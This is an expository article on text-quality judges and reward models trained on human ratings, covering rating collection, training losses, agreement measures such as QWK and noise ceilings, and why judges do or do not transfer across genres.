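# Text-quality judges trained on human ratings: transfer across genres and use as oversight signals

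## How a model is trained to score text against human ratings

A learned judge is a model trained on human ratings to score or compare pieces of text. The raters may have graded school essays, arguments, translations, stories or a chatbot's answers. Given a new text, the judge should output roughly the score those raters would have given it. Automatic essay grading goes back at least to the 1990s. More recently, companies that develop large language models have used the same technique to decide which of a model's answers to reinforce. In both settings, a judge often has to score texts unlike any its raters saw. How much to trust those scores depends a good deal on how people rated the original texts and how training used their ratings.

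A *domain* is a kind of text from a given source, such as restaurant reviews on Yelp. The *quality notion* is the question that annotators (the people who rate the text) answer, such as "is it convincing?" or "would you recommend it?"

### Collecting the ratings

A scale is the obvious format for human ratings. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) had annotators score online arguments on a five-point scale from very low to very high, with a "cannot judge" option. They chose this scale after 14 pilot rounds with four trained linguists, who found the steps of an earlier three-point scale too far apart. During the pilots, they also cut the number of scores per text from 15 to four. They kept the finer criteria as questions beside the scale, such as whether the author's order of presentation makes sense. Annotators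 read these questions but did not have to answer them.

Two people who think a text is equally good may still give it different scores, such as a 3 and a 4. In *A Large-Scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by asking a yes-or-no question from *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* by Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019): leaving your own opinion aside, would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it stands in a speech on the topic? A single answer carries little information, so ten people judged each argument.

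Annotators can also compare texts. Toledo and colleagues showed people two arguments on the same side of a topic and asked which one most people would have preferred. This is easier than rating a text alone because the other text gives a reference point, but the labour grows much faster with the number of texts. A hundred texts need a hundred ratings but form 4,950 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.10 for the yes/no question and 0.42 for the pairs. Selection probably explains part of that gap, since the team only used pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these tended to have a clear winner. In 75% of the pairs, the argument with the larger share of yes votes also won the direct comparison.

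The same team used hidden test questions to remove careless raters. For the yes/no task, these questions asked which side an argument took, which, unlike quality, has a known right answer. The team also discarded the votes of anyone who said yes to 80% or more of the arguments.

### From several votes to one score

Training usually needs one target number per text. The simplest is the mean rating, which for yes/no votes is the share of yeses. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) trained models on the five-point ratings. They averaged the linguists' votes and the crowd workers' votes separately, then took the mean of the two averages. With ten crowd workers and at most three linguists, each linguist's vote counted for more than each crowd worker's.

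Averaging the scores discards their spread. In one pilot study, three linguists scored the persuasive power of an apparently ironic defence of censorship at 1, 5 and 2, largely according to how much irony they saw in it. The mean is 2.67, the same as for a text scored 3, 3 and 2, so a judge trained on means cannot learn that the raters disagreed more about the first text.

Gretz and colleagues preferred a reliability-weighted mean. For an argument $a$, let $P_a$ be the annotators who said yes and $N_a$ those who said no:

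$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\sum_{i \in P_a} \text{rel}_i}{\sum_{j \in P_a \cup N_a} \text{rel}_j}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is annotator $i$'s average kappa with the other annotators who share at least 50 judgements with them. This treats reliability as agreement with other annotators, so a perceptive rater with unusual taste loses weight just as a careless one does. To test whether the weighting helped, the team had people directly compare pairs of arguments that the weighted and plain means ranked in opposite orders. People sided with the weighted mean in 59% of cases, a modest improvement that applies only to these disputed pairs. MACE, a statistical model that infers each annotator's reliability and the most likely label together, did about as well against the plain mean (61%), but it pushed most scores towards 0 or 1, which suits a yes/no label better than a gradual one.

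### Two training objectives

Suppose every text now has a target score. Lauscher and colleagues started from BERT, a language model of 2018 that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. On top they put a linear layer, which multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results to give a single score. Training compares that score with the human one, using the mean squared error:

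$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the judge's score for text $i$, $y_i$ the human target, and $k$ the number of texts in the batch. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next batch. Fitting a model to numerical targets in this way is called regression. Because of the squaring, an error of 2 costs four times as much as an error of 1, so where the text gives little clue to the rating, the cheapest prediction is one near the average.

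Pairs call for something else, since they contain no target score, only a winner. The usual answer is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on training language models with human feedback, derives the loss from it step by step. Give each text $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assume that people prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

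$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, that amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

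averaged over all pairs. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

To illustrate both losses, suppose Ines, Paul and Ruth rate two short texts on a five-point scale. Text A reads "Close the bridge: inspectors found cracks in two of its four piers." Text B reads "Close the bridge: everybody knows it is a disgrace."

| Text | Ines | Paul | Ruth | Mean | Judge's score | Squared error |
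|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.64 |

The mean squared error is (0.36 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.50. If Ruth, who gives everything a 3, has a reliability of 0.05 and the other two raters have 0.2 each, weighting the ratings by reliability moves the targets to 4.33 and 1.67 and raises the same judge's error to about 1.08. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner from the ratings, which is text A. The judge's scores differ by 0.6, $\sigma(0.6)$ is about 0.65, and the loss is about 0.44. A judge that output 9.4 and 8.8 would have the same Bradley-Terry loss but a mean squared error of nearly 38 against the unweighted targets.

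Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature. *Lecture 8* of the same course explains why. A single number can represent someone's preferences only if they satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The preferences people express about chatbot answers drift as they work, depend on framing, and can be circular when the material is complex. Circular preferences are rare for short arguments. Toledo and colleagues found that 96.2% of 892 triplets were transitive, though they tended to choose pairs with a likely winner, which must have raised that figure. Drift and framing are harder to dismiss, and neither loss has a term for them.

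### Scalar, generative and prompted judges

A *reward model* is a learned judge whose score developers use to train another model or to select its outputs. The most common kind is the *scalar reward model*. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model that reads the prompt and the answer, plus a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the two into one number. It gives no reasons for its score. Some papers call this a sequence classifier. The design is essentially the same as the BERT judge for arguments, but usually with a larger language model and the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the squared error.

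A *generative reward model* also learns from human preferences, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Razin and colleagues, however, use "generative" for a model that is asked whether an answer is good and whose reward is the probability it gives to the word "Yes", with no written reasoning. Lambert also includes the *prompted judge* in this category. This is a general language model instructed to compare two answers impartially, explain itself, and name the better one or declare a tie. It has not been trained on ratings for the task, so strictly it is not a learned judge, but developers use it for the same purposes. According to Lambert, prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests made for reward models, but they cost less to set up and are widely used.

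### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

The best-known attempt to define argument quality is the taxonomy in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* by Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), which combines theories from Aristotle onwards and has three main dimensions.

*Cogency* concerns logic. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it. *Effectiveness* concerns rhetoric. Argumentation is effective if it persuades the target audience of the author's stance or strengthens their agreement with it. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement all contribute to effectiveness. *Reasonableness* concerns the wider debate. Argumentation is reasonable if it helps resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable counterarguments.

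One of the paper's examples is an argument that everyone, including murderers, has a right to life and that execution violates it. The reasoning is sound enough and the language is clear. But the argument may not move a reader who has a particular murder in mind, and it doesn't address the view that executions deter crime. A rater could fairly score it high on cogency and low on reasonableness.

*Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes overall quality in this scheme as each rater's subjective weighting of the other 14 dimensions. Raters also don't fully separate the dimensions. Among the three experts of Wachsmuth and colleagues, overall quality correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with each main dimension, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Crowd workers rating debate posts for Ng and colleagues gave scores that correlated at 0.83 to 0.96 across the dimensions, quite possibly because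 they scored all four dimensions from one general impression.

### What can change between training and use

The conditions in which a judge is used may differ from those in which it was trained. The texts can change. Gretz and colleagues collected arguments of at most 210 characters that people wrote on request, whereas Lauscher and colleagues used forum posts and reviews of 70 to 200 words. The annotators can also change, for example from linguists to crowd workers, and the two groups may disagree about the same text even under the same guidelines.

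The definition of quality can also change, and this change is the easiest to overlook. Ng and colleagues kept the names of their dimensions constant across domains but told annotators to judge a debate post by how well it justified the author's claim, a forum answer by how well it addressed the question, and a restaurant review by how well it supported the star rating. Even "counterargument" needed a new definition for reviews. The yes/no question about a friend's speech differs even more from these definitions. When experts rated 100 of those arguments on ten dimensions, the best and worst fifths differed most in relevance to the issue and in effectiveness. Reasonableness was not among the ten, so the comparison can't show whether they differed in that too. Moving a judge from one of these collections to the other changes the texts, the question and the raters at once, so a fall in agreement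 with people does not by itself show which change caused it.

Researchers test judges under three arrangements. *In-domain testing* uses new texts from the same domain as the training texts. It can still be demanding because the topics may differ. Gretz and colleagues, for example, trained on 49 topics and tested on 15 others. In *zero-shot transfer*, the judge scores texts from a domain without having been trained on any rated examples from it. *Joint training* fits one judge to rated texts from several domains, then tests it on those domains.

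### Why judges stand in for people

Human raters are too slow and expensive to score all the text that developers need scored. Gretz and colleagues needed about 300,000 votes, from a pool of 600 vetted crowd workers, to score some 30,000 short arguments once. Lambert estimates that a first round of fine-tuning uses around a million prompts, and advises generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt when a reward model will pick among them. A developer who reuses all those prompts has at least ten million texts to score, and will want the scores within hours or days. When a judge does the scoring instead, its output becomes an *oversight signal*, a score or verdict that replaces direct human checking. This signal is used for selection, training and monitoring. In selection, a system generates several answers and delivers the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In training,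 the developer fine-tunes the model on its top-scoring answers, or uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. In monitoring, the judge scores the outputs of a running system and staff read only those below some threshold. A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for every prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure.

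## What agreement with annotators measures and where it misleads

To test whether a judge can substitute for human raters, researchers run it on texts that people have also rated and summarize the agreement as a single number. There are several measures of agreement, and the same judge can score very well on one and poorly on another. A low score can also result from noisy human ratings, texts of similar quality, or a small sample, rather than from a bad judge.

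### Six measures

Let $h_i$ be the human score for text $i$, usually a mean over several raters, and $j_i$ the judge's score. *Pearson's r* measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (j_i-\bar j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Subtracting the means removes any constant offset, and dividing by the standard deviations removes any difference in scale. A judge that scores every story two points too high can therefore still show r = 1 on stories. The error matters when stories are compared with texts of another genre, or when the same cut-off is applied to both.

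*Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, so it also ignores how far apart the scores are. *Kendall's τ* is the share of text pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ties cause problems for both measures. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that a hundred texts rated from 1 to 5 have only five ranks to share. A variant of Kendall's τ called τ-b partly corrects for this.

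*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the text that people preferred, with chance at 50%. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. It counts a narrow miss and a gross error equally. It also depends on which pairs the test contains, and leaving out close calls raises it.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), the usual measure in essay scoring, does penalise offsets. It compares the average squared gap between judge and people with the gap that would result from matching the judge's scores to the human scores at random:

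$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (j_i-h_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_k (j_i-h_k)^2}$$

*Krippendorff's α* has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it estimates chance disagreement from all raters' scores pooled. It can handle any number of raters and missing ratings.

The judges in this table each score five texts that people rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale.

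| Judge's scores | r | ρ | τ-b | Pairwise accuracy | QWK | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 70%, with 3 of 10 pairs tied | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The judge in the top row ranks first by r and last by QWK. Subtracting 2 from its scores would make them agree perfectly with the annotators' ratings, but no rescaling can correct the order of the two pairs that the bottom judge gets wrong. Whether the middle judge beats the bottom one on pairwise accuracy depends on how the tester counts ties. The middle judge gets 85% if each tie earns half credit.

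QWK mixes two kinds of error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, separates them with an approximation:

$$\text{QWK} \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_j\sigma_h}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_h^2+(\mu_j-\mu_h)^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two sets of scores. The fraction equals 1 only if both mean and spread match. For the top judge it is 4/(2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. A published QWK of 0.5 on its own leaves open whether the judge orders texts badly or merely needs recalibrating.

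Krippendorff's α can be low despite high agreement when almost all labels are the same, because chance agreement is then already high and a few disagreements can lower the score sharply. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 26 comparisons between replies from two chatbots, Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, on which all the human raters agreed. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, picked the same winner in 85% of them, yet α was −0.05 because people had preferred GPT-3.5 nearly every time. α also treats raters as interchangeable, which is reasonable for two crowd workers but not for a judge being evaluated against human ratings.

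These differences make results hard to compare. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies of language models grading essays. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which the review recorded it, and r or ρ ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in another 22. The correlations tended to be slightly higher, as one would expect from measures that ignore a consistent gap between model and human scores. The review gives no overall mean because some studies reported only their best result and others an average.

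### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

Work on argument scoring mostly reports r, and work on reward models mostly reports pairwise accuracy. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one converts into the other:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

To see why, draw two texts at random and compute the differences in their judge scores and in their human scores. The judge agrees with the human ratings on the pair when the two differences have the same sign. These differences are jointly normal with correlation r, just as the scores are, so we can represent them as the projections of a random arrow onto two fixed directions separated by an angle $\theta$ whose cosine is r. The projections have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so they have the same sign with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$, which is the formula.

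| r | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 55% | 60% | 67% | 72% | 79.5% | 90% |

Even with an r of 0.63, a judge gets more than one pair in four wrong, and with an r of 0.15 it does barely better than chance. This conversion from r to pairwise accuracy applies to random pairs from a single collection. Tests of reward models usually compare answers to the same prompt, which tend to be closer in quality, and this lowers accuracy. They also often leave out pairs without a clear winner, which raises it. A converted figure is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy on those tests.

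### The noise ceiling

Human scores contain error, so even a perfect judge will not match them exactly. The highest agreement it could reach is the *noise ceiling*. Uto derives it from classical test theory, which treats rater $m$'s score for text $i$ as a true score plus an independent error:

$$X_{im} = T_i + \varepsilon_{im}$$

The true score $T_i$ is the average that the whole population of such raters would give. The *reliability* of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, $\rho_1 = \sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$. It is also the correlation one would expect between two raters. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the true score alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the mean is therefore

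$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

which is the Spearman-Brown formula. Now suppose a perfect judge outputs $T$ itself. Its covariance with the mean rating is $\sigma_T^2$, since the raters' errors are unrelated to $T$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the ceiling:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_{\text{mean}}} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

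Noise in the ratings lowers an imperfect judge's correlation by the same proportion as a perfect judge's. If the judge's scores correlate with the true scores at $q$, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors, the attenuation formula gives an expected correlation with the mean rating of $q\sqrt{\rho_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the mean rating.

Take a single-rater reliability of 0.2, which is low but not unusual for questions of taste.

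| Raters averaged | Reliability of the mean | Ceiling on r | Ceiling on pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 82% |

Two of these raters would put a random pair of texts in the same order only 56% of the time. A perfect judge would still agree with the average of ten of them on 82% of pairs, because averaging cancels most of their individual errors. A model can therefore correlate well with the mean rating even when annotators disagree widely. The meaning of a correlation also depends on the number of raters. An r of 0.63 is close to the best possible against the mean of three of these raters, but against the mean of ten it implies a correlation of about 0.75 with the true scores. Toledo and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.10 for their yes/no question, but if kappa is read as a single-rater reliability, a judge could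 still reach a correlation of up to about 0.73 with the mean of ten votes.

The Spearman-Brown formula has held up in a direct test. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, twice repeated the collection of ratings for a well-known set of 353 word pairs, with 13 people rating how similar the words in each pair were. Reliability across the two repeats was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13. The formula came close to the measured values when given only two ratings per pair. Word similarity is simpler to judge than essay quality, but ratings of spoken English show the same effect. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used an archive in which about 80 trained raters had scored 140 recordings of learners. The raters' fluency scores had an average correlation of only 0.393, yet the reliability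 of their mean was 0.979, which gives a ceiling of 0.99.

Many papers treat the agreement between two human raters as the upper limit for a judge's agreement with annotators. Uto shows that this limit is too low, because it comes from comparing two noisy scores, whereas the judge is compared with the raters' average, in which some of the noise cancels. In simulations with 1,000 essays and two quite noisy raters, whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, a perfect judge reached a QWK of 0.89 against the raters' mean, while the raters reached 0.68 with each other.

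Claims that a judge "beats" human raters deserve the same caution. Uto also calculates that a judge with as much error as one human would correlate with the mean rating at $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$. With a single-rater reliability of 0.2 and ten raters, that is 0.38, so a judge at 0.5 would outdo a typical individual but remain far below the ceiling of 0.85. Uehara's fluency scorer reached 0.818 against the consensus, better than 81% of the individual raters but still 0.17 below its ceiling.

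The derivation defines the true score as the average rating from the whole population of raters, so if most of them overrate long words, the formula counts that bias as part of the true score. Adding raters of the same kind brings the mean closer to their shared opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. Because the formula also assumes that extra raters resemble the existing ones, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the result as an upper bound when applying it to a panel of five language models from different companies. If groups of annotators have different tastes, each group has its own true score and its own ceiling.

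*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which corrects for error in the human scores by estimating how much of the variation in true scores the judge accounts for. QWK treats the human score as correct and counts every difference as the judge's error. The newer measure requires more than one human score for at least some of the texts, because the error in human scores can't be estimated from a single score per text.

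### Restricted range

Correlation depends on how much the texts differ. Telling a brilliant essay from a hopeless one is easy, and a collection that contains both makes any judge look good. Suppose a new domain has a narrower spread of human scores, $u$ times the old standard deviation, while the judge's errors stay the same size. The correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

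If a judge's correlation with annotators is 0.63 in one domain, it drops to 0.38 in a domain where the texts vary half as much in quality. A judge moved from the first domain to the second would appear to transfer poorly, even though it is just as accurate on each text.

The ceiling also drops. In the example with ten raters, it falls from 0.85 to 0.62 if the spread of true scores halves and the raters' errors stay the same. A fair comparison between domains therefore needs a separate ceiling for each.

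*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) gives a real example from a task in which judges rate whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Three prompted judges correlated with the human scores at ρ = 0.860 to 0.920 across the whole test, but at 0.228 to 0.412 on the true matches alone, about fifty pairs. People had given all of these pairs high scores, so there was little variation for the judges' scores to correlate with. The paper's initial suspicion was that the judges were simply following labels in their prompts, but it acknowledges that the lack of spread would lower the correlation even without any such bias.

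Pooling ratings across genres can inflate a judge's correlation with annotators. If people rate most debate posts low and most reviews high, a judge that recognises only the genre will correlate reasonably well with the ratings over both genres combined, but not within either one. A developer who picks the best of several answers to the same prompt needs a judge that can distinguish texts within a narrow range of quality, and a pooled correlation is weak evidence that it can.

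### The length baseline

People often prefer longer texts, sometimes for good reason, since a longer essay has room for more evidence. The *length baseline* is the agreement with people that a judge would reach by counting only characters. Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that Li and colleagues describe, already predicted grades from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation.

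A judge with r = 0.63 is much less impressive if length alone reaches 0.60. To estimate what remains, researchers use the partial correlation, which removes from both sets of scores whatever a straight-line dependence on length explains:

$$r_{jh\cdot l} = \frac{r_{jh}-r_{jl}\,r_{hl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{jl}^2)(1-r_{hl}^2)}}$$

Here $l$ is length, and $r_{jl}$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and length. If $r_{jl}$ is 0.90, the judge's 0.63 falls to a partial correlation of 0.26. This correction can be too harsh because it also removes credit for any real quality that correlates with length. Still, if a paper reports neither the baseline nor the partial correlation, readers can't tell whether its judge is assessing arguments or just measuring length.

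Other simple measures are useful baselines too. Elangovan and colleagues found that ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, correlated with experts' median ratings of the relevance of news summaries at ρ = 0.33. The correlation was 0.39 for ratings from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model prompted as a judge, and 0.54 for those from Mistral Large 2.

### Sampling error

Annotation is expensive, so tests on a new domain are often small. Fisher's z-transformation gives a quick estimate of the uncertainty. It converts r to

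$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

whose standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ texts, whatever the size of r. For r = 0.63 on 100 texts, z is 0.741 and the standard error 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.74, or 66% to 77% in pairwise accuracy. An r of 0.15 on 100 texts has an interval from −0.05 to 0.34, so the judge may be useless there or may be modestly helpful.

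Differences between domains are even harder to establish. If a judge's correlation with annotators is 0.63 on 100 essays and 0.50 on 100 reviews, the difference in Fisher's z is 0.19 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be due to chance. The same difference would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level with a little over 200 texts in each domain.

Comparing two judges requires fewer texts when both score the same ones, because an odd text tends to affect both. Uehara used a paired bootstrap to compare two versions of the fluency scorer, resampling 130 recordings thousands of times and recalculating the gap in correlation each time. The gap was only 0.054, but its 95% interval ran from 0.017 to 0.108. Treating the two correlations as coming from separate recordings would have made the gap look like chance variation.

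Fisher's formula assumes normal scores and independent texts, and real data often violate both assumptions. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a judge with r = 0.275 on 300 chatbot answers and a bootstrap interval of 0.145 to 0.405. Fisher's formula gives a narrower interval of 0.17 to 0.38. Even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, because three answers came from each question and the bootstrap drew answers one at a time as though they were unrelated.

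### Separating the items on which people agree

A single agreement figure for a whole test set averages over texts that people find easy to judge and texts they disagree on. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two by taking datasets with several human labels per item and grouping the items by how many raters chose the most common label. Within each group, they compared the agreement among humans with the agreement between the human majority label and the majority label from 20 runs of a prompted judge.

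Their largest collections were not about quality. They consisted of sentence pairs for which five people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet gave these results on one of them, MNLI:

| Items | Share of the set | α among humans | α between human and judge majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
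| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge disagreed with the annotators on 11% of the items where all five of them gave the same answer. Its overall score still looks as good as a person's because it seems to outperform people on the disputed items, which make up about two fifths of the set.

Part of this pattern comes from how agreement is calculated. Human agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, and on disputed items the judge has an easier test because it is compared with the majority, while people are compared with other individuals. The team illustrated the problem with simulated data in which two raters chose between two labels and a third labeller guessed at random. Whenever the two raters disagreed, the guess had to match one of them, so random guessing appeared to agree with people better than they agreed with each other.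 The judge's error rate on unanimous items is still informative, because noise in the human ratings cannot explain those errors unless all five people made the same mistake.

Three experts rated the quality of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. For coherence, Mistral Large 2's agreement with the experts' median was α = 0.49 overall, 0.35 on the 12% of summaries where all three experts agreed, and 0.55 on the most disputed fifth. But its Spearman's ρ was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62) than on the disputed ones (0.57). The two measures probably conflict because of how Mistral used the scale. Experts tended to agree about very good and very bad summaries, and about a quarter of all summaries had a median of 5, but Mistral almost never gave a 5 and never gave a 1. This lowers α sharply but has little effect on ρ as long as the order is roughly right.

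A median, like a mean, discards the spread of the ratings. Scores of 2 and 4 from a judge are equally far from a median of 3, even if one rater gave the text a 2 and nobody gave it a 4. Elangovan and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that groups texts by their median human score and calculates how far apart the distributions of human and judge ratings are in each group. This accounts for the spread of opinion but misses errors on individual texts that cancel out within a group. They recommend using it alongside the older measures.

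### Judges that agree with themselves

Running a judge repeatedly on the same text is cheap and needs no annotators, but the MNLI results already give reason to doubt that stable scores are a sign of quality. Over its 20 runs, Sonnet agreed with itself almost as much on the items where people were most divided (α = 0.93) as on those where they were unanimous (α = 0.97).

Tiwari had a small version of GPT-2 answer 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions, three times each. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two prompted judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times with a fixed rubric.

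| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| r with the human mean | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average offset, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Noise in the human scores cannot account for the low correlations. The nine annotators correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, and the reliability of their mean was 0.996, so a judge could have reached a correlation of almost 1. Length cannot account for them either, since the partial correlations controlling for it were 0.265 and 0.364. The more consistent judge was also the less accurate. Much of its error was a constant leniency, which does not affect the correlation. A developer could subtract that leniency, but the correlation would still be 0.275.

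This is a single-author preprint about two small models from 2024, so its correlations are weak evidence about larger or newer judges. The annotators' agreement is also unusually high for a 100-point scale, possibly because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad. But the distinction between consistency and accuracy doesn't depend on these details. Repeating a measurement reveals only errors that vary between runs, so it won't reveal that a judge misreads a rubric, because the judge will misread it every time.

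Adding a second judge is not much safer than relying on one. LLaMA and Qwen correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either one's correlation with people, so they shared some errors. Averaging more runs of either judge would have helped even less, because it removes only the variation between runs, which was already almost zero.

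## Three views on why a text-quality judge does or does not transfer

A judge's scores may match human ratings well on debate posts and much less well on restaurant reviews, even when neither noisier ratings nor a narrower range of quality explains the drop. Researchers explain such failures in three ways. Some think the judge was trained on too few kinds of text to learn what good writing has in common across genres (the *shared-trait view*). Others think judges mostly learn cues that happen to predict ratings on their training texts (the *local-cue view*). Still others doubt that there is a common score to learn, because a rating reflects particular readers answering a particular question (a view its holders call *perspectivist*).

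### The shared-trait view

Unsupported claims, muddled order and missing the point are faults in both debate posts and product reviews. If ratings in every genre mostly reflect such faults, they are noisy measurements of one underlying trait. A judge trained on a single genre may still fail elsewhere, because it has no way to separate the trait from that genre's conventions. Adding a second genre helps with this. If longer texts get higher ratings in debates but not in reviews, training on both reduces the weight the judge gives to length, while relevance predicts higher ratings in both.

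Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, make this case for arguments. They used four collections whose annotators had answered different questions: how convincing an argument is, how easily a reader can interpret it, or whether they would recommend it for a friend's speech. From their transfer experiments (see "Argument scorers moved between Q&A posts, debates and reviews"), they conclude that these notions of quality "do not contradict each other" and that one model can serve several domains. They advise training on all available collections together. Their published version, *Cross-Domain Argument Quality Estimation* (2023), keeps the important condition that the training data must represent enough different domains.

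Two notions of quality can be compatible without being the same, and compatibility may be all a developer needs. Wachsmuth and colleagues found high correlations between overall quality and its main dimensions, which fits with the notions being compatible, unless the correlations only reflect raters' general impressions. But a judge that captures only what the notions share will be better at separating good texts from bad ones than at choosing between two good texts that differ in qualities the notions don't share.

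Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, extend the idea to preferences in general. Human feedback is plentiful for English and for short texts, but scarce for Thai or for long essays. They hold that preferences nevertheless convey "domain-agnostic concepts", so a judge can learn the concepts where ratings are plentiful and needs only unrated texts from the new domain. Their method, DIAL, trains a reward model on the rated texts while pushing its internal representations of rated and unrated texts to become indistinguishable.

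### The local-cue view

The squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss both reward any cue that predicts the ratings, whether it works everywhere or only on the training texts. Length is an obvious candidate for a cue that doesn't transfer. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* found that length was the best type of feature for predicting experts' scores for overall quality, and interpreted this as a bias in the collection.

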